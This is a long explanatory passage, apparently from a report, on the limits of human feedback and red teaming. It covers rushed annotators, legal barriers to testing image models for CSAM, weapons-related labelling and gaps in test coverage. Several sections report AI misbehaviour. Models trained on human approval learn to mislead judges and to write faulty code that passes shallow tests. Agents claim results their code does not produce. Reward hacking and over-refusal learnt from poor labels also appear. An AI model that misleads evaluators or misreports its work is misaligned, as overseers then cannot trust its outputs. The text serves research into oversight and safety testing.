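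Annotators' sex, race, politics and other recorded traits barely predicted their inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent annotators would probably not largely exclude any one of these groups. The analysis included 97 annotators, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

Better attention would not solve everything, because annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. A cheap first step is to show people some items twice. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The researchers also recommend an "unsure" option with no penalty, so that annotators can say they have no opinion instead of inventing one.

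### Long answers, code and agents

Careful checking becomes more tedious as outputs grow longer and more technical. In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested what hurried judges miss. Thirty-five people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program worked. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

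The judges saw outputs from models before and after RLHF. On the reading task, where RLHF used a reward model built for the task, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. They approved 65.1% of the model's wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0% before. Their error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In a pilot, judges had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, and the trained model learnt to write faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of.

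In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify serious faults in the training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not answer about 86–88% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the passages. The model could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but it had little chance of learning to give correct ones. In the one setting they re-ran, with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

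The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges. The error rates from that part still show how rushed judges can respond to persuasive wrong answers, however a model came to write them. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

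The outputs that need judging in 2026 are often much longer. Agents, models that carry out many steps with tools, leave transcripts of everything they did. According to *Transect* (2026), which presents software for analysing such transcripts, longer and more parallel tests are narrowing what evaluators can reliably learn about an agent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 800 runs by research agents, explains that some failures are invisible in an agent's final report. The agent may claim a result that its own code does not produce, or describe a method that it never ran. Annotators have to compare the report with the code and logs to find out, which is the dullest part of the job, and those who read only the report will reward false claims that are well presented.

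People can do this work well under good conditions. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students in AI judged long transcripts of agents using computers. They worked from written criteria for each task and had to cite the steps that supported each label. When a second student independently judged 30% of the transcripts from three agents, the two students agreed in 89–99% of cases, depending on the agent, about whether the agent had finished the task. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed coding transcripts for cheating. Their agreement score was 0.82, although they rejected more samples in subjective categories.

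These reviewers had relevant training and mostly faced factual questions. Agreement is also weaker evidence than accuracy, because two people who skim the same polished summary will agree even if it is wrong. Requiring annotators to cite steps helps prevent this, since they have to open the transcript to do it.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator who wants to avoid a tedious task can now hand it to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate of how often this happens. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts and estimated, using keystroke records and a text classifier, that 33–46% of them had used a language model. Language models can summarise easily, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

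Later evidence suggests the practice has persisted. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by a language model, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Others may have missed them, because no reliable detection method exists. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the survey's respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

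The same thing happens in commercial training work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it* adds that the contractors assessed users' prompts and chatbot replies, which is close to the judgement that preference data should contain. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman for the recruitment company Mercor said that some of its contractors had used AI to rate model outputs. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, reports that a New Scientist investigation found many paid trainers using chatbots to do their tasks, against company rules. None of these reports gives a rate, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the preference data submitted as human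 work comes from chatbots.

Machine-made preference labels should be harder to detect than machine-written essays. Researchers in the survey often recognised machine-written answers by their style, and a click on reply A or reply B gives them no writing to examine.

An answer that an annotator borrows from a language model can be good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from large sets of comparisons, found language models more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding. Borrowing does more harm on questions of value, where the developer is paying to learn what people think. The developer also doesn't know that a machine supplied the label, so can't check it as machine output.

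Answers borrowed from a chatbot are also likely to resemble one another. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Language models also appeared to perform better when tested against the resulting labels. Somebody who secretly pastes tasks into a chatbot to save time probably rejects even fewer suggestions than these annotators did.

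### When careless errors cancel out

Careless errors average out in a large dataset if they are independent and centred on what the annotators would have chosen with care. People often defend human feedback by saying that careless errors vary in direction and so cancel out. This is partly true when annotators choose at random, but not when careless annotators tend to make the same errors.

Suppose 65% of attentive annotators prefer a short, accurate reply A to a long, vague reply B, and 30% of all annotators choose without reading the replies. If the careless annotators choose at random, A wins 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 50% = 60.5% of the comparisons. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.62 to 0.43, and more labels of the same kind won't restore it. If the careless annotators all pick the longer reply, A wins only 0.7 × 65% = 45.5%, and the reward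 model scores B higher, an error that more labels of the same kind would reinforce.

Guessing can also do more damage on some subjects than on others. If annotators read short chats closely but guess on long transcripts of agents' work, the reward model learns weaker distinctions for agents' work than for chats. The average error across the whole dataset could look tolerable even if the labels for agents' work contained almost no usable judgement.

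The evidence suggests that labelling errors in practice often go in one direction. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study became more likely to approve wrong answers, and the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms were more lenient about harm. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will also tend to share its mistakes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another source of shared error: the annotator's condition while working. Their term "rater state" covers emotion, attention and self-regulation. If strain changes what annotators reward, people on the same schedule with the same upsetting material could drift together. In their model, the recorded preference for a reply is

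p̄ = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without strain, f is the fraction of labels that annotators give under strain, and δ is the change strain causes in those labels. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the gap between the reward model's scores moves by 0.12. In an idealised version of RLHF, training then multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

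Hiring more people under the same conditions leaves fδ unchanged and may add less information than it seems to. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Most of this is a proposal. The paper gives evidence that content moderators and safety labellers have worked under severe strain and that, under its stated assumptions, a consistent shift in labels would pass into a reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed anybody's preference labels, and their values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. They predict that strained annotators will favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and delay practical advice, which concerns distress more than boredom. None of their five predictions has been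 tested. Testing the most direct one, that this preference grows with exposure to upsetting content, requires records that only companies hold. Their planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. It could not show that annotators' strain caused any difference between the versions.

The framework does reveal a weakness in how developers check reward models, which they usually test against human choices kept out of the training data. If the same tired annotators made those choices, a reward model that has learnt their habits will pass. Developers could test for this by asking rested annotators, with enough paid time, to judge a sample of the items again.

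## What law and physical danger keep out of the data

Better working conditions could help a bored or distressed annotator judge most material, but for some material they are not enough. Even a willing and careful annotator may commit a crime by handling it, lack the training to recognise what is dangerous in it, or need a security clearance to read it. CSAM is the strongest example of a legal barrier.

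### Why developers can't test for CSAM in the usual way

In the United States, testing whether an image generator will produce CSAM carries legal risk at each step of the usual labelling process. Writing the request may count as an attempt to produce the material. If the model complies, the tester has created it. Saving the image is possession, and sending it to a labelling contractor is distribution.

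OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) concludes that it is illegal in the United States to red-team AI models with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. The law is slightly less absolute, because the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material as speech, though not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls (Pfefferkorn, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, 2024). According to Lawfare, images that are not based on any real child are protected unless they are obscene. Section 1466A, a federal statute, covers the obscene ones. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a case in which prosecutors used this statute against a defendant accused of making images of fictional minors with Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator.

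The exception for fictional children is little use to testers. They cannot know before generating an image whether it will resemble a real child or whether a court would find it obscene. A good test also tries to draw out the worst images the model can produce, which are the most likely to be obscene. A cautious company therefore has almost as much reason to avoid the test as if every such image were illegal.

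Nobody can lawfully label the worst outputs, so a developer may have no labelled examples of them. This is an extreme form of data missing not at random.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises Stanford researchers' July 2025 finding that legal risk hinders red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the team interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025. They included educators, police, legislators and victims as well as platform staff, so only some could have known how companies test models. Companies also have an interest in telling researchers that they need legal protection. The interviews are good evidence that the law deters testing, but they can't show how many faults went undetected as a result.

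*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a similar account from an interview with David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from outside partners who are authorised to store and review CSAM. He said Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

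Some testing does happen. Meta, Microsoft and other companies committed in 2024 to principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts do such work. Few companies describe their methods publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods, such as tests that stop short of producing an image.

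The legal limits also hold back research on defences. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff et al., 2026) sets out 15 open problems, many of which are hard because researchers cannot lawfully make or hold the material. There is no public benchmark for comparing filters that detect harmful prompts and outputs. Most organisations have no access to offenders' real prompts, so the prompts that red teamers invent may not resemble them. The limits also hinder work on stopping offenders from retraining a model on CSAM, because methods for making a model resist a task often require training on that task.

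A developer that removes abuse images from its training data still needs to test what the model can produce. Thorn suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can combine the two. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results on such combinations to Mithani. After her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce a combined image, in this case a child wearing glasses.

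### Proposals for a US safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford report, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, which would let technology companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Mithani's article also describes weaker options that would not need a new statute:

- The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testing. It did something similar in 2022, when it stopped charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against computer hacking.
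- The president could issue an executive order, though a later president could revoke it, and the Justice Department could also withdraw its own letter.
- Individual companies could reach private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn points out that this would not scale.

Some states have acted alone, including Arkansas, whose law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing. A state exception gives no protection from stricter federal law, however, and a letter from the Justice Department would not bind state prosecutors. By August 2025, 45 states had laws covering AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). A company that tests in several states would need protection from federal prosecutors and from those in each state.

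OpenAI's policy blueprint, published in April 2026, recommends that states protect good-faith efforts to detect and report exploitation, preserve evidence, conduct safety research and red teaming, and develop better protective technology. It also asks federal policymakers for clear protection for image-based red teaming, in cooperation with the Justice Department. OpenAI had already backed a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which would protect companies that take responsible steps to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content.

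In the blueprint, OpenAI also asks states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a crime even when the model refuses. This would help police catch offenders, but it would also make a safe harbour more necessary, because red teamers who test whether models refuse such prompts could be breaking the law.

OpenAI would benefit from the safe harbour it proposes. The blueprint opens with endorsements from two state attorneys general, the head of an alliance of attorneys general and the president of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of CSAM. None of the four mentions the safe harbour in their endorsement. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress oppose making red teaming safer for AI companies because they think large technology companies should be punished rather than helped.

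### The Grok scandal

A scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok revived the debate in January 2026. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk launched a feature that let users of the social network X ask Grok to edit a photograph, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Grok posted the edited photograph on X. Many users asked it to undress people.

*Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok sexualised more than three million images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group did not examine the prompts and could not tell whether a picture was already sexual before the edit, so its figure may be too high. The New York Times's more conservative estimate was 1.8 million, about 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok generated between 31 December and 8 January.

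Pfefferkorn used the scandal to renew the call for a safe harbour in a New York Times article. According to Newser's summary, Pfefferkorn urged Congress to hold immediate hearings and compared AI developers' position with that of security researchers before the Justice Department protected them in 2022. In an interview for PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Pfefferkorn was more cautious about whether a safe harbour would be the easy solution suggested in the Times headline.

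Many politicians focused on xAI's responsibility and on remedies for victims. Democrats on the House science committee wrote to Musk to ask why he had permitted the images (*Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images*, 2026). The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to NCOSE's *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026). Neither step would make testing easier, and in April OpenAI was still asking for federal protection.

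There is no good evidence that a lack of testing caused the scandal. The campaign group estimated that fewer than 1% of the sexualised images showed children. xAI could have tested whether Grok would undress adults by using photographs of consenting volunteers, without risking a breach of CSAM law. A safe harbour helps only companies that want to look for faults, and xAI had been loosening its restrictions on sexual content for months. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports a change in the law but doubts that xAI was much interested in a safer model.

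### The UK's testing defence

Britain has gone further than the United States in writing an exemption into law. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would give authorised testers a legal defence. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the law either blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), peers heard the same argument and a warning that testers who created illegal images could be prosecuted.

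The bill already contained a power to authorise tests of software made for generating child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes how the government widened this power to also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences. The defence covers work done while testing technology, or in connection with testing it, to find out whether somebody made or adapted it to create prohibited material or whether it could be used that way.

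Section 112 lists the offences. For England and Wales they include:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs of children, and possessing other prohibited images of children;
- making or possessing a generator of child abuse images;
- possessing a manual on child abuse;
- publishing obscene material and possessing extreme pornography;
- sharing an intimate image without consent, or creating or requesting a fake one of an adult.

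The section has similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the Secretary of State can change them by regulation.

The Act does not say which organisations will qualify. The UK Government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. The Home Office memorandum says the Secretary of State could also authorise civil servants to run tests.

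Until the defence takes effect, a British developer who generates CSAM in a test faces the same offences as before. The power to make the regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence requires the government to make them and both Houses of Parliament to approve them. The government does not appear to have made them by early December. AISI and the Home Office planned to design the conditions with experts from industry, law enforcement, universities and child protection groups.

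The Act's definition clearly covers generating an image to test whether a model will do so. It is less clear whether a developer could have annotators grade the images and then use those grades to train a reward model or a filter. The words "in connection with" might cover this, or the conditions of an authorisation might forbid it. If they forbid it, developers could test a model for this fault but would have to correct it without labelled examples.

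The defence permits testing but does not require it. An amendment proposed by Baroness Kidron and three other peers, printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have made providers of online services, including large language models, assess the risk that people would use their services to create child abuse images. A provider regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The section of the Act on image generators does not include this duty. Campaigners quoted in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* also argued that the government needed to do more.

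Even a compulsory test before release would miss some abuse. AISI notes that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, especially those they can download and run on their own computers. A model that refuses every request in its developer's tests may comply after somebody else retrains it.

Criminal law can also give developers a reason to check their models' safeguards. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues conclude that developers, researchers and company heads may be criminally liable for assisting a user who generates CSAM. Liability depends mainly on intent, but the quality of a provider's content moderation can affect the assessment. But the most direct check, trying to generate CSAM with the model, is legally dangerous because creating and possessing the material is generally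 banned.

### Could an exemption shelter abusers?

The main objection to an exemption is that offenders could use it as cover. Somebody caught generating abuse images could claim to be testing a model, and an offender might seek a job in online safety to get access. The objection is serious because testers and offenders can behave in exactly the same way. Both write prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and both may end up with illegal images on a computer. Only their purposes differ, and a prosecutor would have to prove the purpose.

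Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract, so that a member of the public could not invent a research project after an arrest. This would help, but an offender could still get a job or set up a small company. OpenAI's blueprint would also exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful behaviour from the safe harbour.

Under the British scheme, testers would need permission before they began, so nobody could raise the defence for the first time in court. The Act allows the government to attach conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to cover its costs, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Home Office memorandum discusses the risk that an authorised tester might ignore the safety conditions.

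Images could also leak or harm the people who have to look at them. The government's expert group is supposed to design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. These risks are a reason to use few testers, delete images promptly, and let testers record only what the developer needs to know.

Prior authorisation seems to protect better against impostors, but it reduces coverage. A few approved organisations cannot test every model, and Kale and colleagues point out that safety work already tends to neglect the hobbyists who modify and share models. A small group of testers may also think of fewer attacks than offenders do. For material this harmful, the lost coverage is probably worth accepting, as long as approved testers can examine models made by others and share what they learn.

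### Answers that are dangerous to write down

A written answer about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is not automatically illegal, so the law leaves more room for testing. But an accurate answer could help somebody cause mass casualties, and the risk grows as more people handle it. Normal labelling adds to that risk because it sends the same item to several annotators and stores it in a large dataset.

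Most annotators also can't judge such answers. A technical paragraph may contain hazardous information, a textbook fact or nonsense stated confidently. Telling these apart can take years of specialist training, and annotators without it have to judge by how the text sounds.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers on a hazardous subject, and 50 of them are dangerous. Annotators without specialist knowledge flag whatever looks alarming, which includes 30 of the dangerous answers and 300 of the 950 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the 330 flagged answers are dangerous. A model trained on these labels would learn to refuse many legitimate questions about biology or chemistry (over-refusal). It would also learn that the 20 dangerous answers the annotators missed were acceptable. A specialist who reviewed only the flagged answers would correct the false alarms but would not see those 20, which are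 among the 670 answers nobody flagged.

Nuclear weapons add the problem of secrecy. Governments classify much of the knowledge that annotators would need, so a company's staff may be unable to check whether an answer is correct. People who can check it may not be allowed to tell the company exactly what is wrong.

Laboratories and governments have responded by dividing the work. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's technical staff, and Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for developing the classifier. Anthropic could therefore develop the classifier without being told the secrets behind the list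 or collecting real answers about building a weapon.

This arrangement fills part of the labelling gap, but with less information than an ordinary label provides. Anthropic's staff can check whether the filter follows the list, but they can't easily check whether the list omits something because they lack the necessary knowledge. A filter can also stop a dangerous answer from reaching a user without changing the model's tendency to write one. If a developer relies on filters for the most hazardous subjects, the model's values on those subjects may still depend on what it learnt elsewhere.

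Governments also test models directly. Companies can give AISI access to a new model before release, and its specialists can report on risks without publishing the dangerous details. That access depends on politics as well as expertise. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. The administration had reversed that decision by 11 October. While the request stood, a team able to make rare judgements might have had no access to a model it was willing to test.

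The arrangement for nuclear weapons resembles Thorn's work on CSAM in that engineers build a system without seeing the material it is meant to catch, and rely on an authorised partner to tell them how well it works. This slows each round of correction. A government can assemble specialists to read a model's answers about weapons, but Mithani reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children is the only group that the US government authorises to handle CSAM.

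### Terms of service and outside testers

Independent researchers could cover some of what companies and governments miss, but the companies' own rules discourage them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a company's usage policy generally forbids prompts that draw out many kinds of undesirable output, even when the output is lawful. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, which are the user's contract with the company. A researcher who asks a chatbot to write hateful propaganda, to test whether it will, may therefore break that contract.

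The penalties can include losing access to the model and even legal action. A closed account can end a project that depends on one company's model. Researchers can avoid this most easily by studying milder subjects, so the rules most affect the topics with the least outside judgement.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection. Researchers who look for ordinary software faults already had much of this protection through company promises, established ways of reporting faults and the Justice Department's policy.

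Progress since then has been slow. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that AI safety researchers still lacked comparable protection. Company policies did not allow them to bypass the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. BILETA (2026), a British association of technology lawyers, was still asking the government in January for safe harbours for people who red-team high-risk models.

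Companies have these rules because they can't easily tell a researcher seeking weapons advice from an attacker who claims to be a researcher. A registration scheme could help, in which companies check researchers' identities and agree on the subject of each test in advance. But it would also give companies some control over who examines them, which is a problem when the tests are meant to be independent.

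An independent researcher who wanted to test a commercial image generator for CSAM would need both a government exemption to avoid criminal liability and the company's permission to avoid having their account closed. Under Pfefferkorn's proposed limit, the researcher would also need a contract with a company, so researchers who wanted to remain independent of the developers would still have no protection.

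## How much of the range of harms red teaming covers

To find and fill gaps in its tests, a developer needs to measure coverage, which is how much of the range of situations a model will meet the tests include. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive view of a system's possible harms as the main aim of red teaming. Nobody has a complete list of those harms, so developers have to compare their tests with something less complete, such as a list of categories or the law.

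### Three ways to measure coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to sort attacks into categories and count them. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *SORRY-Bench* for ten public datasets of unsafe requests. They merged the datasets' own categories into a taxonomy of 44 topics and had GPT-4 assign each request to one. Four of the researchers then read the requests that fitted no topic, and added or split topics until they agreed the taxonomy needed no more changes.

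Fraud, sexual content, system intrusion and social stereotypes dominated the data. Self-harm appeared less than a third as often as fraud, and crimes involving animals were also scarce, as they were in Anthropic's 2022 attack data. Xie and colleagues wrote new requests to build a balanced test with ten requests per topic. But their taxonomy came from the same ten datasets, so a harm missing from all ten would not show up as a gap.

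Testers can use counts of each category of harm to direct new tests towards the rare ones. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on when to interrupt an unsafe AI agent, describes adding 512 records of unsafe behaviour from red teaming to a training dataset. The share of reporting faults in the data grew 7.9-fold, and the share of failures to respond to incidents grew 3.2-fold. Environmental harm still had almost no coverage.

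A category can look well covered when it contains the same attack many times in different words. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that a dataset with more than 100 supposedly harmful actions mostly reworded the same ones. To detect this repetition, researchers can convert each attack into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and plot the results, as Anthropic did in 2022, so that similar attacks appear close together. Empty areas of the plot are harder to interpret, because they could represent harms that nobody tried or regions where no sensible request would fall.

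A third method measures coverage against an outside standard. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drew a taxonomy of 314 specific risks, grouped into 45 broader categories, from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It compared three benchmarks (standard sets of test requests) with those 45 categories. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32, HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. Twenty-one categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks, and none of the three covered non-consensual nudity, automated decision-making or discrimination against protected groups.

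The last of these absences is odd, because SALAD-Bench draws on Anthropic's 2022 attacks, in which discrimination was among the most common topics. The taxonomy's separate category for hate speech probably explains it. Coverage figures therefore depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between categories.

Laws and policies also leave out some harms. Regulators and companies tend to write rules about harms that have already attracted attention. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that AIR 2024 does not specify which risks might arise outside institutional frameworks, and that it tests models only through single exchanges.

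*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, looks at methods of attack. It used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers and sorted them into 507 types. It then placed the types in a grid of 24 cells, based on four attacker aims and six kinds of defence an attack might get past. HarmBench and two benchmarks for agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together covered at most six cells, or 25%. None of the six benchmarks in the wider audit tested attacks meant to disrupt a service.

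The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, although some contain over a hundred types of attack and others none. By the paper's counts, the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. The 81% figure overstates coverage, because a benchmark can cover a cell without testing every type in it. The grid also has a single row for all attacks that produce harmful text, from insults to weapons advice, so it can't show which subjects testers avoid.

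### What 500 attacks can rule out

Two simple estimates show how much a developer can learn from a sample of attacks. The first applies when a harm never appears. If the harm makes up a share p of all attacks, the chance that 500 randomly drawn attacks all miss it is

(1 − p)^500

When p is 0.6%, this chance is about 5%. A developer who finds no examples in 500 attacks can therefore be about 95% confident that the harm's share is below 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

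The second estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, predicts how often new types of attack will appear. If 15 of the 500 attacks are of types seen only once, the Good-Turing estimate is 15/500, so about 3% of further attacks will be of new types. This works because an attack picked at random from the 500 has a 15 in 500 chance of being the only one of its type, in which case its type would have been new if it had arrived last. The next attack has about the same chance of being a new type.

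The share of attacks that count as new depends on how broadly the developer defines a type. Nearly all will be new if every rewording is its own type, but hardly any will be if the developer sorts attacks into 20 broad topics.

Both estimates cover only what these testers would do next under the same instructions, so they leave out anything the testers would never try. Suppose nobody on a red team is willing to write about child abuse. After 5,000 attacks without one on the subject, the rule of three puts its share of the team's attacks below 0.06%. That is correct, but it doesn't measure how the model handles the subject. If 2% of hostile requests from real users concern child abuse, the red team will have left the model untested on that 2%.

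The number of testers matters as well as the number of attacks. About 50 people wrote most of Anthropic's 2022 attacks, so a random sample of those attacks would be a weak guide to what new testers would try. A developer that wants to know what its team has missed would learn more by recruiting a second team with a different background and counting the types of harm that only the second team finds.

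### How researchers choose what to test

Researchers often take their lists of harms from earlier work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, all had backgrounds in computer science, and only three came from industry. So the interviews are better evidence about published research than about testing inside AI companies.

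Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually kept the definitions of harm that came with them. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the results comparable. Reusing datasets is reasonable for each researcher, but it carries the same omissions from paper to paper.

Participants who included only some harms had to rank them. One collected mostly requests for illegal suggestions because they seemed "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Severity is a good reason to test a harm first, but ease is a worse one because models may need the most guidance on cases that are hard to judge. Another participant's team built a dataset about social stigmas and kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

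Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single exchanges of one request and one reply, though several knew that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply later in the conversation. Their approach helps explain why they didn't test longer conversations. Twenty treated red teaming as a search for successful attacks, and typically measured success by the share of attempts that worked. Single requests suit that approach because they are quick to run and score. It is also hard to recruit people to judge the results, and one participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many to read.

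The researchers neglected context partly because they lacked the knowledge to judge it. One participant working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another pointed out that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Even so, none of the 22 participants reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

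A subject can go untested because it is hard to score or absent from a familiar dataset. These reasons have little to do with disgust or fear.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major research venues. Fifty-three reused an existing taxonomy of risks, four proposed a new one and 19 used none. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. The review may have missed industry reports and papers that use other terms for red teaming.

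### How companies narrow the search

Red teams inside companies can also be under pressure not to find too much. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, including company red teamers, contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Testing usually started after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes or a delayed release.

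One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another worked on a weather-forecasting system. When the testers found a fundamental weakness in it, the company's leaders were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks.

Regulators' rules can also narrow red teaming. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Even if such a test covered the whole list, it could miss harms expressed in other words. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, which would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

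The red teamers rarely consulted users. When Ren and colleagues asked the red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to consumers on the company's own platform.

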